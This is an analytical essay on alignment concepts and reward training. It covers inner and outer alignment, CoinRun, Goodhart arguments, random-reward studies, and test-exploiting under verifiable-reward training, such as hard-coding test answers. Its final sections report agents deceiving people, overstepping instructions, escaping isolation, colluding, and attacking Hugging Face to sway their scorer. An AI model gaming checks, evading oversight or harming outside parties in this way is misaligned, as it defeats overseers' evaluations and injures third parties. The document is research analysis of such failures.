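Turner would drop the idea that a loss represents a goal, because it is unclear what that idea predicts. Saying that a loss is aligned with writing good novels could mean that a system can get a low loss only by writing a good novel, that the best possible output in some idealised version of the problem is a good novel, or that training with this loss produces a model that writes good novels when asked. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, the CoinRun agent could earn its reward only by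 reaching the coin, yet training on that reward produced an agent that ran past coins placed in new positions. Turner suggests that developers say how they want a system to think and act, and why they expect a particular loss to produce such a system.

On this view, Kokotajlo's question about which text GPT-3's base objective covers has no answer, and how GPT-3 continues a news article dated 2035 depends on what it learned.

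### Outer and inner alignment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined outer and inner alignment in 2019. Outer alignment means "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". Inner alignment means making a mesa-optimiser's internal objective match the loss function. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for outputs that do well by some internal objective.

Hubinger later reworded both definitions. Outer alignment became the problem of finding a loss or reward such that a model optimising for it would be desirable. Inner alignment became the problem of giving a reason to expect that training will produce a model that optimises for that loss or reward.

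Researchers often cite CoinRun as an example of an inner alignment failure, because the agent went the wrong way even though the reward was correct. But the original definition requires an internal objective, and the agent may not have one. A network that turns each picture of the game into a button press could run to the right without representing any destination. In that case, saying that the agent has the goal of going right summarises its behaviour, and the summary is useful as long as it predicts what the agent will do in new levels.

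*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* contains Turner's main objection to the inner and outer alignment pair. It criticises a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want, then get the AI to care only about that objective. Suppose they want an AI that makes diamonds, and they succeed in training it to care about how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect its plan to produce. By the AI's standards, a plan that fools the person into expecting a million diamonds is better than a plan that makes a thousand.

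The developers would therefore need a scoring method without mistakes that a very capable system could find. Turner knows of no such method for any real-world task, even one as simple as duplicating a strawberry and doing nothing else. He blames the plan for this difficulty and argues that developers should instead try to produce an AI that cares about diamonds rather than about evaluations of diamonds.

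In his comparison, a loss function is a chisel for shaping the network, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. The simplest rule for reinforcement learning shows what he means:

change in weights = step size × reward × slope of ln(probability of the action taken)

The reward multiplies the weight update, which strengthens or weakens the computations that led to an action. The update rule does not require the model to value reward. An action the model never took in training has no effect on the weights, however large its reward would have been. If a cleaning robot could have pressed a button for a huge reward but never did, that reward did not train it to press the button.

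This shows that a model doesn't automatically come to aim at its reward, but it leaves open whether some models do. If a model ever began choosing actions by trying to get a high reward, and those actions got one, the same rule would strengthen that way of choosing. Turner also points out that people don't usually value the reward signals in their own brains above everything else. That supports his view to the extent that human learning resembles training a network, and this resemblance is disputed.

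### What the older terms are still good for

In the discussion of Turner's four senses, a researcher from the Alignment Research Center replied that developers should still ask whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss. If it would, gradient descent will tend to correct it given enough time, and developers can concentrate on failures of optimisation and on harm done before the correction. A model selected for low loss across many varied situations will probably also have a low loss in some new ones.

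The same researcher proposed predicting GPT-3's behaviour without deciding what its goal is. The method is to estimate the model's knowledge and reasoning ability, then work out the best guess these would allow about the next token if the text came from the training distribution. For the article dated 2035, this suggests a science fiction continuation. The researcher asked for evidence that Turner's approach predicts the behaviour of existing models at least as well. That is a fair demand, because the claim that "the loss shapes the network" doesn't by itself specify what kind of network results.

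The same writer also noted that how the loss is physically computed matters mainly when the score depends on the consequences of a model's actions. Training on fixed documents can't favour a model that interferes with the computer that calculates its loss, but training an agent that can act on a computer might.

Another commenter defended the idea that a reward can misrepresent an intention. A developer might reward unwanted behaviour, as when a label records medical spending instead of health, or might reward only wanted behaviour while the agent learns the wrong motive, as in CoinRun. These problems have different remedies. In CoinRun, changing the reward rule would only have made things worse, so the researchers had to change the levels.

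Turner prefers to say that the training process rewarded a bad action, or that it strengthened bad reasoning behind a good action. This describes the same two failures more concretely, so much of the dispute is about vocabulary. Both sides agree that developers should check which outputs score well, and that the answer doesn't determine what the model learns.

### Falling short of the objective

A weaker assumption is that a trained model at least behaves as if it were minimising its loss, whatever it aims at. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it is almost always false. They start from a standard way of dividing up a model's excess loss. The numbers here are invented:

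| Function | Population loss |
|---|---|
| The best possible function | 0.20 |
| The best function the network can represent | 0.22 |
| The network's function with the lowest training loss | 0.30 |
| The function that training returns | 0.26 |

The approximation error is 0.02, because the network can't represent every function. The estimation error is 0.08, because the training data are only a sample. The optimisation error, which comes from not reaching the lowest training loss, is −0.04. The excess loss is the sum of the three, 0.06.

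Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or more, but the optimisation error can be negative, as it is here. A model whose training is stopped early can do better on new data than the function that best fits the training data, which is why early stopping helped Sagawa and colleagues. But the sum of the three errors can't be negative, and it is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so Maier and colleagues' conclusion still holds.

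They consider estimation error the most serious because it changes the objective that training lowers. A deployed model can also change the distribution it is supposed to fit, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like.

They follow other writers in calling the shortfall "inner misalignment". This usage is far broader than Hubinger's definition, since it would include a classifier that mislabels a blurry cat. An excess loss of 0.06 could come either from scattered mistakes of that sort or from the system consistently pursuing something else.

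Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because of this gap and because it is difficult to write down what people want. They appeal to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it. They argue that past some point, further optimisation may make a system worse by its developers' standards, and that nobody can find that point in advance. Over-optimised reward models show that such a point can exist. But Maier and colleagues treat severe failure as the plausible default largely because nobody has shown that the gap is harmless, which is weaker support than evidence of harm. Their argument still adds a general reason to doubt LaCroix's claim about good proxies, because training a model on a proxy doesn't guarantee that the model will optimise it.

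### When the target is whatever passes

Developers now train many models for mathematics and coding using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the rewards come from automatic checkers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program marks each one. The program may compare the final answer with a recorded one for mathematics, and it runs tests for code. The training data doesn't contain a complete correct output in either case, so the target is any output that passes.

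Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The tests check that it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3] and 9 for [4, 9]. A function that returns the last number passes both tests. It would fail a third test with [5, 2], but a function that recognises all three lists and returns stored answers would still pass.

Training treats all passing attempts alike. In a common method, the push on an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

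- If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25 and each passing attempt gets a push of 0.75. It makes no difference if one of them solved the problem and the other stored the answers.
- If the problem is impossible and one attempt passes by exploiting the tests, the average is 0.125 and the exploit gets a push of 0.875. All the honest attempts get a push of −0.125.

An impossible problem can therefore teach a model only to cheat.

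*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, concludes that the structure of the errors matters a great deal. As with labels, correct answers still earn a higher average reward when errors are occasional and random. But if a checker passes every answer that contains a particular phrase, a model that solves 30% of the problems could raise its average reward from 0.3 to 1 by always adding that phrase.

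The model also has to find the error. If it would produce the phrase once in a million attempts, the chance of it appearing in 8,000 is less than 1%. According to the synthesis, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its checker even after researchers had primed it to, while Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size did not. A weak model can thus look honest because it hasn't found the exploit, and a checker that is adequate for one model may not be for its successor. Whether a model exploits its checker also depends on how much it is trained and how often honest work is rewarded.

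### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that some models got better at mathematics when trained with rewards unrelated to correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* gives the main figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Training with rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewards for wrong answers, or only for using the right format, also helped.

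When a coin toss decides the reward, no strategy can raise its expected value, so the model can't have improved by pursuing it. The reward also contained no information about mathematics. On average, the updates that make any given answer more likely should cancel out those that make it less likely.

One explanation is clipping, a common rule that limits how far a round of training can move a probability. With a limit of 20%, once a token's probability is more than 20% above or below its starting value, the method discards pushes further from that value but still applies pushes back toward it.

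Suppose one token starts with a probability of 0.1 and another with 0.9. Clipping pulls the rare token back if its probability rises above 0.12 or falls below 0.08. It also pulls the common token back up if its probability falls below 0.72. But the common token's upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping reverses only its large falls. Random rewards can therefore reinforce behavior that is already common in a model.

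Training that strengthens a model's existing habits helps if those habits are good. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen's habit of reasoning in a style that resembles code. Suppose a model uses this style for 60% of problems and gets 70% of them right, but only 40% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 58%. If it starts using the style for 95% of problems, its accuracy rises to 68.5%, though it hasn't learned any mathematics.

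Later tests cast doubt on how much the gains had to do with reasoning at all:

- Shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It had probably seen many of them in pretraining. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random and wrong rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for a Llama model or eventually made it worse. Much of Qwen's apparent gain came from adapting to the template that researchers had wrapped around each question. Training mostly brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without the template.
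- The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that this kind of training switches a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares clipped training on random rewards to methods that make a model more certain of its choices without feedback on whether they are correct. Becoming more certain in this way can bring out ability the model already has, but it can also make the model settle on a poor solution.

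Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and argued that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. The paper treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, an openly available model, with random rewards, replacing the problems with strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Such an instruction indicates what sort of behaviour to produce but contains no answer for the model to recall.

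All these explanations attribute the improvement to abilities the model already had. They also bear on Turner's question about what it means for a loss to be aligned with a goal. Training on random rewards, which don't favor good mathematics, still raised the model's mathematics scores, whereas the correct reward in CoinRun produced the wrong result. Correct rewards probably helped Qwen partly in the same ways as random ones, so the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards doesn't measure how much it learned from being told which answers were right.

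### Habit or aim?

Unlike random rewards, a flawed checker gives a model something to aim at. A model that exploits the flaw may be following a habit that training reinforced, such as hard-coding test answers whenever a problem looks difficult, or it may be reasoning about how to get a high score. If developers repair the checker by changing the tests, the habit stops earning rewards and training can weaken it, but a model that aims at the score will look for another flaw.

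Exploits alone rarely reveal whether a system pursues its reward or has only learned behaviour that was rewarded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to complete the task or appear to complete it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Agents that cared about their scores would behave this way, but so would agents that had learned to make work look finished because automated checks rewarded it.

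Better evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, because investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, each of which could have several motives.

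| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%. The exact numbers are uncertain because an AI model classified the motives and METR had no time to check its work carefully. METR also says the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

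Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find agents stealing answers. But the agents already had a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed the scorer would also check how they had got it, and they wanted to make an illegitimate answer look legitimate. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

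This is close to the test of changing what a system believes about its scoring. The agents acted on their belief about the scorer, even though the belief was false and made them miss an easy pass. Repeating tricks that had worked before does not easily explain days of research into one scorer. One agent also called off an experiment after judging that the experiment was more likely to spoil the agent's own result than to improve it.

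Other behaviour doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the outcome. Several of these agents believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no attempts to benefit from others' work without contributing. An aim such as "get passes for agents like me" or a general habit of cooperation would fit better.

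The agents worried that the scorer would read the record of their actions, but they seemed unconcerned that it might also read their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript would see. One of several possible explanations METR mentions is that OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned in training that scorers don't look there. If so, training had shaped what the agents expected of the scorer, and their pursuit of the score came partly from habit.

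A commenter on Cotra's article suggests the simpler explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and that influencing the evaluator was a useful step. This could be true of agents that were still looking for a legitimate solution. It fits less well with agents that had concluded their task was impossible and kept looking for a way to make the scorer pass them.

Even for those agents, "the model pursues its reward" is imprecise. They were taking a test and were trying to get a pass from the scorer they imagined. That pass is different from the number that changes a model's weights in training, and pursuing it is different from wanting their weights changed. In Turner's terms, saying that an agent cares about its score doesn't specify which score.

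METR's investigation didn't cover how training produced these motives. A more direct experiment would give the same agents the same tasks and tell some of them that nobody would score the result. METR couldn't have run this experiment on the main model involved because it had no access to that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either.
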